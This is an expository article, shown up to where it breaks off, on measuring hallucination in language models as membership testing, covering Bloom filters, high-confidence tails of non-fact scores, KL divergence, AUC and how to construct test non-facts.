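# Measuring a model's confidence in strings it should reject, and what the high-confidence tail says about hallucination

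## Strings a model should accept and strings it should reject

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present a plausible falsehood as true. One way to study this is to reduce it to a yes-or-no task by measuring the model's confidence in a candidate statement and comparing it with the right answer. A model that has memorised a set of facts should assign high confidence to those facts and low confidence to every other plausible statement. In practice, some of the other statements score as high as the facts, so the score alone can't distinguish them from the facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, formalise the task mathematically with tools from the study of compact data structures.

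### A birthday with 365 candidates

In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Leap years aside, the question has 365 candidate answers and one true one. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, use the same count to illustrate how rare truth is among plausible claims. Now suppose that a model's training data contained the birthdays of 1,000 people. Pairing each person with each date gives 365,000 claims, and these make up the universe, the set of all plausible claims about which someone might query the model. The 1,000 true pairings are the facts, which the model should accept. The other 364,000 are non-facts,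 which it should reject. (The data-structure literature says "keys" and "non-keys".)

Another person, whose birthday never appeared in the training data, adds 365 claims to the universe, one of which is true. Guo and Li count all 365 as non-facts under the closed-world assumption, which treats any claim outside the known set as a non-fact, even if it is true. They use this assumption to make the task easier. Rejecting all 365 dates amounts to answering "I don't know", which is the correct response, so the model never has to guess at something it could not have learned.

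Other explanations of hallucination depend on those unseen facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A closed world removes this source of error, so any false acceptances that remain must have a different cause.

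For each claim, the model returns a confidence score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is one of the facts. The model accepts every claim whose score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and 950 of the 1,000 true birthdays score at least that high, recall is 95%. If 3,640 of the 364,000 false birthdays do too, the false-acceptance rate is 1%. The model has then accepted 4,590 claims, and nearly four in five of them are false because false birthdays outnumber true ones by 364 to 1.

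Log-loss grades scores without a threshold. The penalty is −ln(s) for a fact with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a non-fact. A true birthday gets a penalty of 0.05 if scored 0.95 and 0.69 if scored 0.5. A false birthday gets a penalty of 0.01 if scored 0.01 and 3.0 if scored 0.95, and the penalty is infinite if it is scored exactly 1. Because the penalty rises steeply where the model is confident and wrong, one might expect training on log-loss to remove confident errors first.

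### Facts that no rule predicts

Birthdays suit this purpose because a person's birthday can't be inferred from anything else about them. Guo and Li call such items, which also include phone numbers, random facts. They have no pattern, so a model can get them right only if it saw them in training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, similarly distinguish "arbitrary" facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic. The sum of 417 and 385 doesn't have to be stored because it can be computed, but no procedure produces a person's birthday. If all dates are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits per person, whatever method is used.

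Recognizing real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books, takes both rules and memorization. An ISBN begins with 978 or 979, and a checksum determines its last digit from the other twelve. These rules are enough to reject most 13-digit strings, but a model must again rely on memorization to tell which of the remaining numbers belong to actual books.

The one regularity in birthdays is that each person has a single date, so a tester sure of one date could reject the other 364. Guo and Li's setting removes even this clue by drawing the facts uniformly at random from the whole universe. Their main theorem concerns the sparse limit, in which facts are a vanishing share of that universe. Birthdays are only moderately sparse, at 1 in 365, while one of their experiments uses 10,000 random 13-digit identifiers, or one fact per billion possible strings.

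The restriction to random facts also keeps the closed-world assumption reasonable. Xu and colleagues separate atomic facts, which a model has to store, from composite facts, which follow from atomic ones by a rule. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model might derive this without having seen it in training. The closed-world assumption would wrongly count that valid inference as accepting a non-fact.

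### Membership testing with a Bloom filter

In computer science, membership testing means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Burton Bloom published a method that uses little memory in 1970, and Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004) work through the mathematics in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*. A Bloom filter starts as a row of bits, all 0, and uses several hash functions, each of which maps a string to a fixed, random-looking position in the row. To store a claim, the filter sets the bits at the claim's positions to 1. To check a claim, it computes the positions the same way and accepts the claim if all the bits there are 1. If any bit is 0, the filter rejects the claim, which is certainly not in the set.

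A stored claim always passes, because storing it set its bits to 1 and nothing resets them. The filter therefore makes no false rejections. It does make false acceptances, because stored claims can together set every bit that a non-fact maps to.

If the filter has 8,000 bits, or 8 per birthday, and uses six hash functions, about 53% of the bits are 1 after the 1,000 true claims are added. The filter accepts a false birthday if all six of its bits are 1, which happens with a probability of just over 2%. It therefore accepts nearly 7,900 of the 364,000 false birthdays, or about eight wrong dates per person in addition to the right one.

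A Bloom filter is a poor choice for birthdays, because 8.5 bits per person would record the date exactly if the list of people is already available. It is more useful when there are far more possible strings, because its false-acceptance rate depends on the number of bits per stored item, not on how many other strings exist. Recording exactly which 10,000 of the ten trillion 13-digit strings are facts takes about 31 bits per fact. A Bloom filter with 8 bits per fact falsely accepts only about 2% of the rest, but that is about 200 billion strings.

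How much a false acceptance matters depends on what happens after it. Bloom's own application was a hyphenation program. A few simple rules handled most words, and the filter held the remaining tenth or so, which the program had to look up in a table. A false acceptance led to one unnecessary lookup. A language model answering from memory has no such table to catch the error.

### What the scores look like

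The fact distribution is the distribution of the confidence score over randomly drawn facts, and the non-fact distribution is the same for randomly drawn non-facts. Each can be plotted as a histogram running from 0 on the left to 1 on the right.

A perfect tester gives every fact a score of 1 and every non-fact a score of 0. A single score that carries a positive share of the distribution, as each of these does, is called an atom. A Bloom filter also gives every fact a score of 1, but its non-facts form two atoms, with about 98% at 0 and about 2% at 1, the same score as the facts.

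Trained models give smoother score histograms. *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filters* (Vaidya, Kraska and colleagues, 2020) studies membership testers that first score each item with a machine-learning model. In one application, the stored set is a list of malicious web addresses, and the model scores an address from features such as hostname length. Listed addresses tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two histograms overlap. The original version of this design accepts every address above a threshold without further checks, and a small backup Bloom filter holds the listed addresses that scored too low, so that none of them is wrongly rejected. Harmless addresses above the threshold are falsely accepted.

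Unlike web addresses, random facts have no features that a model can learn from. Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to recognise a fixed set of random letter strings, which served as the facts. Most non-facts scored near 0, but a minority scored in the same high range as the facts. This overlap was clearest when the facts' own scores were close together.

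Tail mass is the share of non-facts whose score reaches a stated high threshold. It equals the false-acceptance rate at that threshold. The separate name is useful because it refers only to non-facts that score like facts, while a false-acceptance rate can be measured at any threshold.

By a "heavy tail of hallucinations", Guo and Li mean only that a visible share of the non-facts score close to the facts. Even a Bloom filter, which outputs only 0 or 1, has a heavy tail in this sense. The phrase can mislead readers who know some statistics, because in probability theory a heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail falls off more slowly than an exponential curve. Insurance losses are a typical case, where the largest claim can be far bigger than all the others. A score that cannot exceed 1 has no such extremes.

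### Why the average can hide the tail

Two invented models for the birthday universe show what an average leaves out. Both give every true birthday a score of 0.95.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the 364,000 non-facts | all at 0.058 | 98% at 0, 2% at 0.95 |
| Average score on non-facts | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Average log-loss on non-facts | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Non-facts that score as high as facts | 0 | 7,280 |

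A and B have the same log-loss, and B has the better average score. But with a threshold of 0.5, A makes no errors, while any threshold at which B accepts even one true birthday also makes it accept 7,280 false ones. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, does distinguish A from B. B is also more realistic, since Guo and Li proved that its shape is the optimal one under log-loss when memory is limited.

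The tail is also distinct from miscalibration. A model is calibrated if 95% of the claims it scores at 0.95 are true, and likewise for every other score. Calibration therefore depends on which claims the model is given. If we query model B with equal numbers of true and false birthdays, about 98% of the claims at 0.95 are true, so the model is slightly underconfident. If we query it with the entire universe, 1,000 facts and 7,280 non-facts receive that score, so only 12% are true and the model is severely overconfident. The score distributions for facts and non-facts are the same in both cases.

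Recalibration would not remove the problem either. If every score of 0.95 were changed to 0.12, model B would be calibrated over the whole universe, but the 7,280 false birthdays would still share their score with the true ones. The tail mass above a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would then be zero, which is a reason to tie the threshold to the facts' own scores, for example to the score that 95% of facts reach. In the extreme case, a model that scored every claim at 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated over the birthday universe but unable to tell facts from non-facts. Kalai and colleagues make a similar observation about the weaker form of calibration in their theory, which a model meets if it spreads its probability evenly over all strings.

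### Which hallucinations fit the setting

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* lists factual fabrication, inconsistency with instructions and failures of reasoning among the forms of hallucination. Of these, membership testing deals with factual fabrication, and in particular with atomic claims, which are single statements that are true or false on their own. It best fits what the same paper calls confabulation, where a model answers without the necessary knowledge and its answers may contradict each other across attempts, as Kalai's three birthdays did.

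Longer answers need to be split into separate claims before scoring. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, DeepSeek's answer gave a title, a university and a year. Each gets its own score, since an answer can be right about one and wrong about another.

Reasoning errors fall outside this framing. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, can be counted from the word in the question, so the failure is unrelated to how many facts the model can store. Unfaithful summaries also fall outside, because the same sentence can be faithful to one document and distort another, so there is no fixed set of facts to test it against.

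## Comparing the two score distributions with histograms and KL divergence

We can compare a model's scores on facts and non-facts by plotting a histogram of each on the same grid, then computing how far the two differ. The usual measure is KL divergence, though it is easy to estimate badly. The divergence from facts to non-facts is very sensitive to a high-confidence tail in the non-fact scores, while the divergence in the other direction barely changes.

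### From scores to one number

1. Score every fact. The list of facts is finite and known, so it needs no sampling.
2. Score a random sample of non-facts in the same way. The universe is usually too large to score in full.
3. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins and use the same bins for both groups. Guo and Li use 50.
4. Divide each bin's count by the group's total. This gives kᵢ, the share of facts in bin i, and nᵢ, the share of non-facts. Plot both on a logarithmic axis.
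5. Add up kᵢ log₂(kᵢ/nᵢ) over all bins. A bin without facts adds nothing.

The logarithmic axis matters because the tail is small. On a 10 cm tall chart with a linear axis, if the tallest bar represents 90% of the non-facts, a bin with 0.1% of them gets a bar about 0.1 mm high. A logarithmic axis makes that bar easy to see because it gives every factor of ten the same height. It also makes the tail look bigger than it is, since the bars' areas are no longer proportional to their shares. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so an empty bin has no bar.

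The ratio kᵢ/nᵢ in the sum is how many times as common scores in bin i are among facts as among non-facts. Its base-2 logarithm expresses this ratio in bits, with each additional bit doubling the ratio. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the facts, so bins with more facts get more weight.

### A worked example with three bins

Models C and D are invented, like A and B in the previous section. They give identical scores to facts and differ only in their scores for non-facts.

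| Share of scores in each bin | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, both models | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Non-facts, model C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Non-facts, model D | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For model C the sum is 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.90) + 0.08 × log₂(0.08/0.09) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.01). The three terms are −0.11, −0.01 and 5.84, which add up to about 5.7 bits. For model D the terms are −0.11, 0.05 and 2.85, for a total of about 2.8 bits.

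Almost all of the difference comes from the high bin. Model D puts ten times as many non-facts there, and because 90% of the facts are in the same bin, the tenfold rise costs 0.90 × log₂ 10, or 3 bits. Other common measures react much less:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Non-facts in the high bin | 1% | 10% |
| KL from facts to non-facts | 5.7 bits | 2.8 bits |
| KL from non-facts to facts | 4.9 bits | 4.2 bits |
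| AUC (defined below) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average non-fact score, using bin midpoints | 0.20 | 0.25 |

### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence from non-facts to facts is the sum of nᵢ log₂(nᵢ/kᵢ), which averages over non-facts instead. Most non-facts score low, so the low bin dominates the sum, contributing 4.9 bits for model C and 4.6 for model D. The high bin contributes −0.06 and −0.32 bits. A tenfold increase in confident errors therefore changes the total by little more than half a bit.

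The reverse KL mostly measures how rarely facts fall where non-facts are common, which is closer to a measure of forgetting. If a model moved the last 2% of its facts out of the low bin, the reverse KL would become infinite, no matter how many non-facts scored high.

Published work uses both directions. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and took KL from hallucinated to non-hallucinated outputs, which corresponds to going from non-facts to facts. They compared the models' raw outputs at each word position to find where in an answer the two groups differ, and hypothesised that a larger divergence goes with fewer classification errors. They did not compute that correlation exactly because, they noted, differing performance scales and non-linear interactions make it hard. Either direction may work for locating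 a difference, but a KL value can't be used to judge the tail unless its direction is stated.

### What an average leaves out

As with models A and B, the average non-fact score reveals little about the tail, rising only from 0.20 for model C to 0.25 for model D.

Measurements on language models also show differences that averages miss. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, between hallucinated and faithful outputs for 80 model-dataset pairs. The two distributions still differed significantly in all 80 pairs after each group's mean was subtracted. But the samples pool every token of every output, and with samples that large, even small differences can be statistically significant. Before the means were subtracted, the median Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the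 largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1, was small, at 0.10.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studies membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. With the difference in means removed, the scores of training and non-training texts nearly coincided over the central 80% of the distribution but diverged from the 90th percentile upwards, where training texts were overrepresented.

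The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is poor at detecting small tails, because the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions either lies well below the top of the score range or hardly changes when a few more non-facts score at the top. The distance between facts and non-facts is 0.89 for model C and 0.83 for model D.

### AUC and false acceptance at fixed recall

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fact, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUC is the standard measure in hallucination detection, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, uses it as its primary metric.

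AUC is not very sensitive to a tail because one minus the AUC equals the false-acceptance rate averaged over every level of recall. This average is 2.0% for model C and just under 7% for model D, so a tenfold difference in the high bin becomes about a threefold difference in the average. The corresponding AUCs are 0.98 and 0.93, which both look respectable.

The false acceptance rate at fixed recall does not involve the averaging. It is the share of non-facts that score above a threshold, which is set at the score that a chosen share of facts reaches. For 90% recall, the threshold is the bottom of the high bin, and the false acceptance rates are 1% for model C and 10% for model D.

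Comparisons must state the recall level because it can change the result. At 98% recall, the threshold drops to the bottom of the middle bin, and the rates become 10% and 15%. Model C's advantage shrinks from tenfold to one and a half times, because accepting the last weakly remembered facts also means accepting its mid-scoring non-facts. Reporting the rate at several recall levels avoids relying on a single choice.

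Some papers replace or supplement AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both areas, on the grounds that hallucinated tokens are rare within a response and the precision-recall curve is more sensitive to rare items. The drawback for membership testing is that precision, like calibration, depends on the mix of test items. In the high bin, model C's false-acceptance rate is 1% both on a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts and on the whole birthday universe of the previous section, but its precision is 99% on the first and 20% on the second.

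*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) evaluates models that judge whether a response contains a hallucination. Besides AUC, it reports the share of a judge's errors made with confidence of 0.9 or more. This measures confident mistakes directly, but as a share of the judge's errors rather than of the items it should have rejected. A judge with 5 confident errors out of 10 errors therefore scores 50%, while one with 100 out of 1,000 scores 10% despite making 20 times as many confident errors.

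Two confidence estimators with similar average error rates can perform differently under a strict error limit. In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained add-on networks to estimate the confidence of a system that answers questions about videos, so that it answers only when its confidence is high enough. They measured the share of questions it could answer while keeping the error rate among its answers below a set limit. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the error rate was 8.8% for a version that used only audio features and 9.2% for one that used only visual features. With a 20% error limit, they could answer 90.6% and 91.0% of questions, respectively. With a 1% limit, the audio version could answer 10.2% and the visual version 3.6%.

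That last comparison depends on a handful of high-confidence errors, so it is noisier than the others. It also matters most to someone who needs nearly all answers to be right.

### How binning, empty bins and smoothing change the estimate

Merging bins never increases the true KL divergence. Vaidya and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove this for two bins, showing that the merged bin's term is at most the sum of the two original terms. The general rule is the data-processing inequality, under which no processing of the scores can increase the divergence between two distributions. Guo and Li use it to show that a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can be as memory-efficient as one with finer scores when errors are counted only as false acceptances and false rejections.

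The loss from merging can be large. In the worked example, joining the middle and high bins lowers model C's KL from 5.7 to 3.1 bits and model D's from 2.8 to 2.5. The gap between the models shrinks from 2.9 bits to 0.6 because the wide upper bin mixes model C's harmless mid-scoring non-facts with its few confident errors.

Fine bins are therefore most useful near the facts' own scores. How fine depends on the score:

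- When language models state their confidence in words or numbers, they often settle on a few values. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to spread out their stated confidences, because performance at low error rates depends on fine distinctions that vanish if answers cluster at 0.8 or 0.9. With such clusters, moving a bin edge from just below 0.9 to just above it can move a large part of both histograms.
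- Probabilities of generated text can differ very little between right and wrong answers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average log-probability per token differed by about 0.05 nats (units of the natural logarithm) between correct and incorrect answers, with heavy overlap. That is a factor of about 1.05 in probability, which a grid of ten bins could miss.

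Narrower bins can make the estimate infinite, because a bin that contains facts but no sampled non-facts adds a division by zero to the sum. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) points out that this has a nonzero probability at any sample size, so the plain estimator has infinite bias.

They add a small constant a to every bin of the non-fact histogram so that no bin is empty. The estimated share of non-facts in bin i becomes (Nᵢ + a)/(N + aB), where N is the number of sampled non-facts, B is the number of bins and Nᵢ is the number of non-facts in bin i. The fact histogram doesn't need this correction.

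The result can depend heavily on the constant a. Suppose 910 of 1,000 sampled non-facts score low, 90 score in the middle and none score high, and the facts are distributed as in the worked example. The estimate is 8.7 bits with a = 1 and 11.7 bits with a = 0.1. The data are the same in both cases, so the 3-bit difference comes entirely from the choice of a, which has nothing to do with the model.

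A better formula cannot solve this problem in general, because no estimator has a finite worst-case error over all pairs of distributions. Bu and colleagues prove this, and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) reaches the same conclusion. The proof by Bu and colleagues uses pairs of distributions that are very hard to distinguish by sampling. Suppose two models each give high scores to half of all facts and low scores to the other half. One also gives a high score to 1 non-fact in 2,000, and the other does so with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Neither model is likely to give a high score to any of 200 sampled non-facts, but the true KL divergence is 4.5 bits for the first model and 720 bits for the second.

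Both papers obtain a finite error by assuming an upper bound on the ratio kᵢ/nᵢ, which amounts to assuming that the tail is not too thin. For a trained model, nobody knows that bound in advance.

An infinite KL can be correct. Guo and Li show that if a model accepts some facts and no non-facts, the KL between its accept-or-reject outputs is infinite. A sample that misses a thin tail gives the same result. In that situation, reporting that none of N sampled non-facts reached the threshold is more informative than reporting a smoothed KL.

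Even an exact KL value doesn't determine the shape of the histograms. Model C's KL would also be 5.7 bits if every fact had the same score and 1.9% of non-facts shared it, since log₂(1/0.019) is 5.7, but in fact 1% of its non-facts fall in the high bin. KL also ignores the order of the bins. Reversing all of Model C's scores, so that most facts scored low and most non-facts high, would leave its KL at 5.7 bits but lower its AUC from 0.98 to 0.02. False acceptance at fixed recall would reveal such a reversal, so it is worth reporting alongside the KL.

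### The same sum as memory saved by a Bloom filter

The KL divergence from facts to non-facts appeared in the design of membership testers before Guo and Li connected it to hallucination. Vaidya and colleagues studied how much memory a Bloom filter can save by using a scoring model. The earlier design from the previous section has one threshold and one backup filter, while their partitioned version divides the score range into several regions and gives each its own backup filter with its own false-positive rate fᵢ.

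A filter that holds m items at a false-positive rate f needs c × m × log₂(1/f) bits. The constant c is about 1.44 for a standard Bloom filter and 1 for the theoretical optimum. With M facts in total, region i holds M × kᵢ of them, so the backup filters together need

c × M × Σ kᵢ log₂(1/fᵢ) bits.

The overall false-positive rate is Σ nᵢ fᵢ. The designer wants to choose the fᵢ that make this rate equal a target F while using the least memory.

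Lowering fᵢ slightly costs memory in proportion to kᵢ/fᵢ and reduces false acceptances in proportion to nᵢ. At the optimum, the ratio of cost to benefit, kᵢ/(nᵢ fᵢ), must be the same in every region. Otherwise the designer could save memory by loosening one region and tightening another. So fᵢ is proportional to kᵢ/nᵢ, and because the kᵢ add up to 1, the target fixes the constant:

fᵢ = F × kᵢ/nᵢ.

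Substituting this into the memory formula gives c × M × [log₂(1/F) − Σ kᵢ log₂(kᵢ/nᵢ)]. An ordinary Bloom filter needs c × M × log₂(1/F). The difference is c × M × KL, where c is the constant, M is the number of facts, and KL is the divergence from facts to non-facts. The net saving is this difference minus the size of the scoring model.

With a target of 0.1% and model C's scores, the best rates are 0.002% in the low region, 0.09% in the middle and 9% in the high region. For c = 1, an ordinary filter needs 10.0 bits per fact. The partitioned filter needs 4.2 bits with model C's scores and 7.2 with model D's, excluding the size of the model itself.

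These rates bear on hallucination because they spread the false acceptances over the regions in the same proportions as the facts, with 2% in the low region, 8% in the middle and 90% in the high. This follows from the formula, by which region i's contribution to the overall false-positive rate, nᵢ fᵢ, equals F × kᵢ. Among the items that this filter accepts, the region gives no further clue about which are false, because the design has already used all the information in the scores to make the best use of its memory.

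The derivation holds only if every fᵢ is at most 1, the rate at which a filter accepts everything. At a target of 2%, model C's high region would need a rate of 1.8, and the formula would give a slightly negative amount of memory. *Fast Construction of Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter with Theoretical Guarantees* (Sato and Matsui, 2024) gives the corrected version. Regions that hit the limit get a rate of 1 and no backup filter, and the others share the rest of the target. Model C then needs about 0.46 bits per fact, compared with 5.6 for an ordinary filter.

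To choose the regions, or bins, Vaidya and colleagues start with many narrow segments, typically 1,000, and search for the grouping into a few regions that keeps the KL as high as possible. Each region's contribution to the KL depends only on its own shares, so dynamic programming can do the search by building the best grouping step by step from smaller ones. Sato and Matsui made the construction up to 76 times faster at the default setting of five regions. In the original experiments, four to six regions were enough and going beyond 25 brought no noticeable gain, so a few well-placed bins can preserve most of the divergence that a fine grid would show.

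The method saves more memory when the model separates the two groups better. For a false-positive rate of 0.1% on malicious web addresses, an earlier design with two filters and one threshold used 3.3 times as much space as this method. On malware files, where the scores overlapped more, the earlier design used 1.2 times as much. Vaidya and colleagues tried training the scoring model to maximise KL divergence directly, but saw no significant improvement over an ordinary squared-error loss.

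These savings come from features that the stored items share. Random facts share no features, so the scoring model would have to memorise them. By Guo and Li's theorem, the KL is also the minimum memory a model needs per fact in the sparse limit, so for c = 1 the model's own size would cancel the saving.

### Histogram KL on a language model's answers

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) applied histogram KL to answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They asked it roughly 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, HotpotQA and NQ-open, then asked again with the start of the answer already filled in, for example "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". For each question, they computed the log of the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's, adjusted for length.

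They made one histogram of this ratio for questions the model first answered correctly and another for those it got wrong, smoothed both with a Gaussian filter, and computed the KL divergence between them. The filter spreads each count over neighbouring bins. This helps with empty bins, as an added constant does, and the filter's width affects the result just as the constant does.

Hedged openings separated correct answers from wrong ones better than confident openings did. On NQ-open, "I am not sure but it could be" lowered the average log-probability by 0.15 for correct answers and 0.23 for wrong ones, while "It must be" lowered it by 0.17 and 0.18.

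The separation came largely from wrong answers that changed when the prompt did. On HotpotQA, 45% of the wrong answers stayed the same under the hedged opening, compared with 88% of the correct ones. When Joo and colleagues looked only at the unchanged answers, the ratio was nearly useless for telling right from wrong, with an AUC around 0.5 in all cases but one, where it was 0.607. All the falsehoods in their sample were answers the model itself had produced, which are much harder to reject than random strings from the universe.

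## Which non-facts to test, which score to record, and how many samples to take

The histogram of a model's confidence in non-facts depends on which strings the tester draws, which number the tester records as the confidence score, and whether the sample is large enough to include the high-confidence tail.

The choice of inputs alone can greatly change a measured rate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random prompts make a language model repeat itself almost endlessly. They built several sets of random prompts, each based on a different model's vocabulary. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the estimated rate was 5.0% with one set and 0.09% with another. A false-acceptance rate is likewise hard to interpret without a description of the non-facts used to measure it.

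### Four ways to construct non-facts

The simplest non-fact is a random string. In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts are 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the universe is all 26¹⁵ such strings, or about 1.7 × 10²¹. To make a non-fact, a tester draws 15 letters at random and checks that the string isn't one of the facts, though a match is very unlikely. Facts and non-facts come from the same distribution, so a model can tell them apart only by memorizing the facts.

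A uniform random sample will practically never contain a near miss, meaning a string that differs from a fact in a single letter. Each fact has 375 of these, which makes about 5.7 million in total, but that is only about 3 quadrillionths of the universe. A model could accept every near miss with no visible effect on the measured rate.

Replacing one part of a fact is a way to produce near misses deliberately. The false birthdays in the first section are near misses because the person and the date are both real and only the pairing is wrong. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses statements such as "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic". Palembang is in Indonesia, and a model has to know something about the city to reject the claim.

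The replacement should come from another fact on the list. If a tester picked countries at random from an atlas, small countries would turn up more often in the false statements than in the true ones, and the country alone would help a model distinguish the two. Swapping countries between facts keeps each country equally common in both groups.

A third method invents the names. Dies and colleagues used a program that builds names letter by letter from the frequencies of letter pairs in existing statements. They used database checks, tagging by a model and web searches to remove names that matched something real, then put the rest into the same sentence templates. One result is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They class such statements as neither true nor false, but in a closed world these statements are non-facts.

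ISBNs need non-facts that obey the rules for real ones. Guo and Li took 10,000 real ISBNs from the catalogue of Open Library as their facts and generated non-facts as follows:

1. Take the first four digits from those of real ISBNs, for example 9780.
2. Draw the next eight digits at random, for example 52719384.
3. Compute the check digit. Multiply the twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add up the products, which gives 97 here. The check digit is whatever brings the sum to a multiple of 10, so it is 3.
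4. Discard the result, 9780527193843, if it is one of the 10,000 facts.

### Non-facts that a rule can reject

Suppose a tester compared real ISBNs with uniformly random 13-digit strings instead. Only 1 random string in 5,000 starts with 978 or 979 and has a valid check digit. A model that knew these two rules but no particular books would accept every fact and reject 99.98% of the non-facts. The KL divergence from facts to non-facts would be log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, none of which would reflect memory of particular books. That is more than three times the 3.4 bits that Guo and Li measured in one run with matched non-facts.

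Their recipe doesn't remove every clue, because the match stops at the fourth digit. In a real ISBN the publisher's code comes later, and not every possible code belongs to a publisher. A model that had learned which codes exist could still use that rule to reject some of the generated numbers.

Synthetic names have a subtler version of this problem. "Norminsk" has the letter patterns of a real name, but a model has probably never seen it, whereas it has seen Palembang many times. The model could reject every synthetic statement because the names are unfamiliar, without knowing which country any real city is in. A low false-acceptance rate on synthetic names is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on swapped ones. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether a model remembers which city goes with which country or only recognises names.

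A small, separate classifier can reveal surface clues. The tester trains it on half of the facts and an equal number of non-facts, then tests it on the other half. The classifier can't have memorised facts it has never seen, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the non-facts differ from the facts in some way that can be detected without memory. The same test is useful in membership inference. For example, if all the texts outside the training data were written after the model's release, the dates they mention could distinguish them from the training texts.

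### Non-facts that turn out to be true

The last step of the ISBN recipe removes only the 10,000 chosen facts, so a generated number may belong to some other real book. In a closed world it still counts as a non-fact, and the model is trained to reject it. But if the model was pretrained, its pretraining data may have included that number, and a high score could reflect genuine memory.

Replacing part of a true statement doesn't always make it false. Changing the country in "Santiago is in Chile" can give "Santiago is in the Dominican Republic", which is also true because that country has a city called Santiago. Many drugs treat several conditions, so replacing one condition with another may also produce a true statement. Birthdays are safer to swap because each person has only one.

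A small share of true statements can swamp the tail. If a share c of the supposed non-facts is true, and the model accepts true statements at rate r and false ones at rate f, the measured rate is

(1 − c) × f + c × r.

With f = 0.1%, c = 1% and r = 95%, the measured rate is 1.05%, about ten times the real false-acceptance rate. In a sample of 10,000, the model would accept about 105 statements, and 95 of them would be true.

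The tester can find those 95 and correct most of the error by looking up only the 105 accepted statements instead of all 10,000. The problem hardly arises with uniformly random strings, because so few of them are facts.

### A trained classifier's output

Guo and Li's small transformers end in a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates how likely a string is to be a fact when facts and non-facts are equally common, as they were in each training batch. It does not estimate that probability for the universe of all strings, where facts are a tiny share.

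The score also depends on how heavily the training loss weights facts. If a string looks equally typical of facts and non-facts to the model, its best score under log-loss is 0.5 when both groups count equally, 0.8 when facts count four times as much, and 0.2 when they count a quarter as much. Guo and Li varied this weight between 0.25 and 8, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in all their runs. A threshold set relative to the facts' scores avoids this problem.

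The sigmoid also compresses scores near 1. With 50 equal bins, scores of 0.981 and 0.9999 land in the same bin, though the first corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1 and the second to odds of 10,000 to 1. Plotting the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), separates them. Just below 1, the 16-bit format in which these models were trained can represent only multiples of 1/256. If the scores are stored in that format, all those that round to 1 become tied, and the histogram shows a spike at 1 that the model may not have produced.

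For an existing language model, the classifier can be a probe, a small model trained on the larger model's internal activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a probe that divides its probability among "true", "false" and "neither". They chose it partly because a model's answers to prompts may not be calibrated. With three classes, "true" can have the highest score at just above one third, so a cut-off of 0.5 may miss statements that the probe classes as true. They set the threshold at the lowest "true" score among those statements. A false acceptance by a probe is hard to interpret because the error may be in the probe rather than the language model.

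### The probability of "True"

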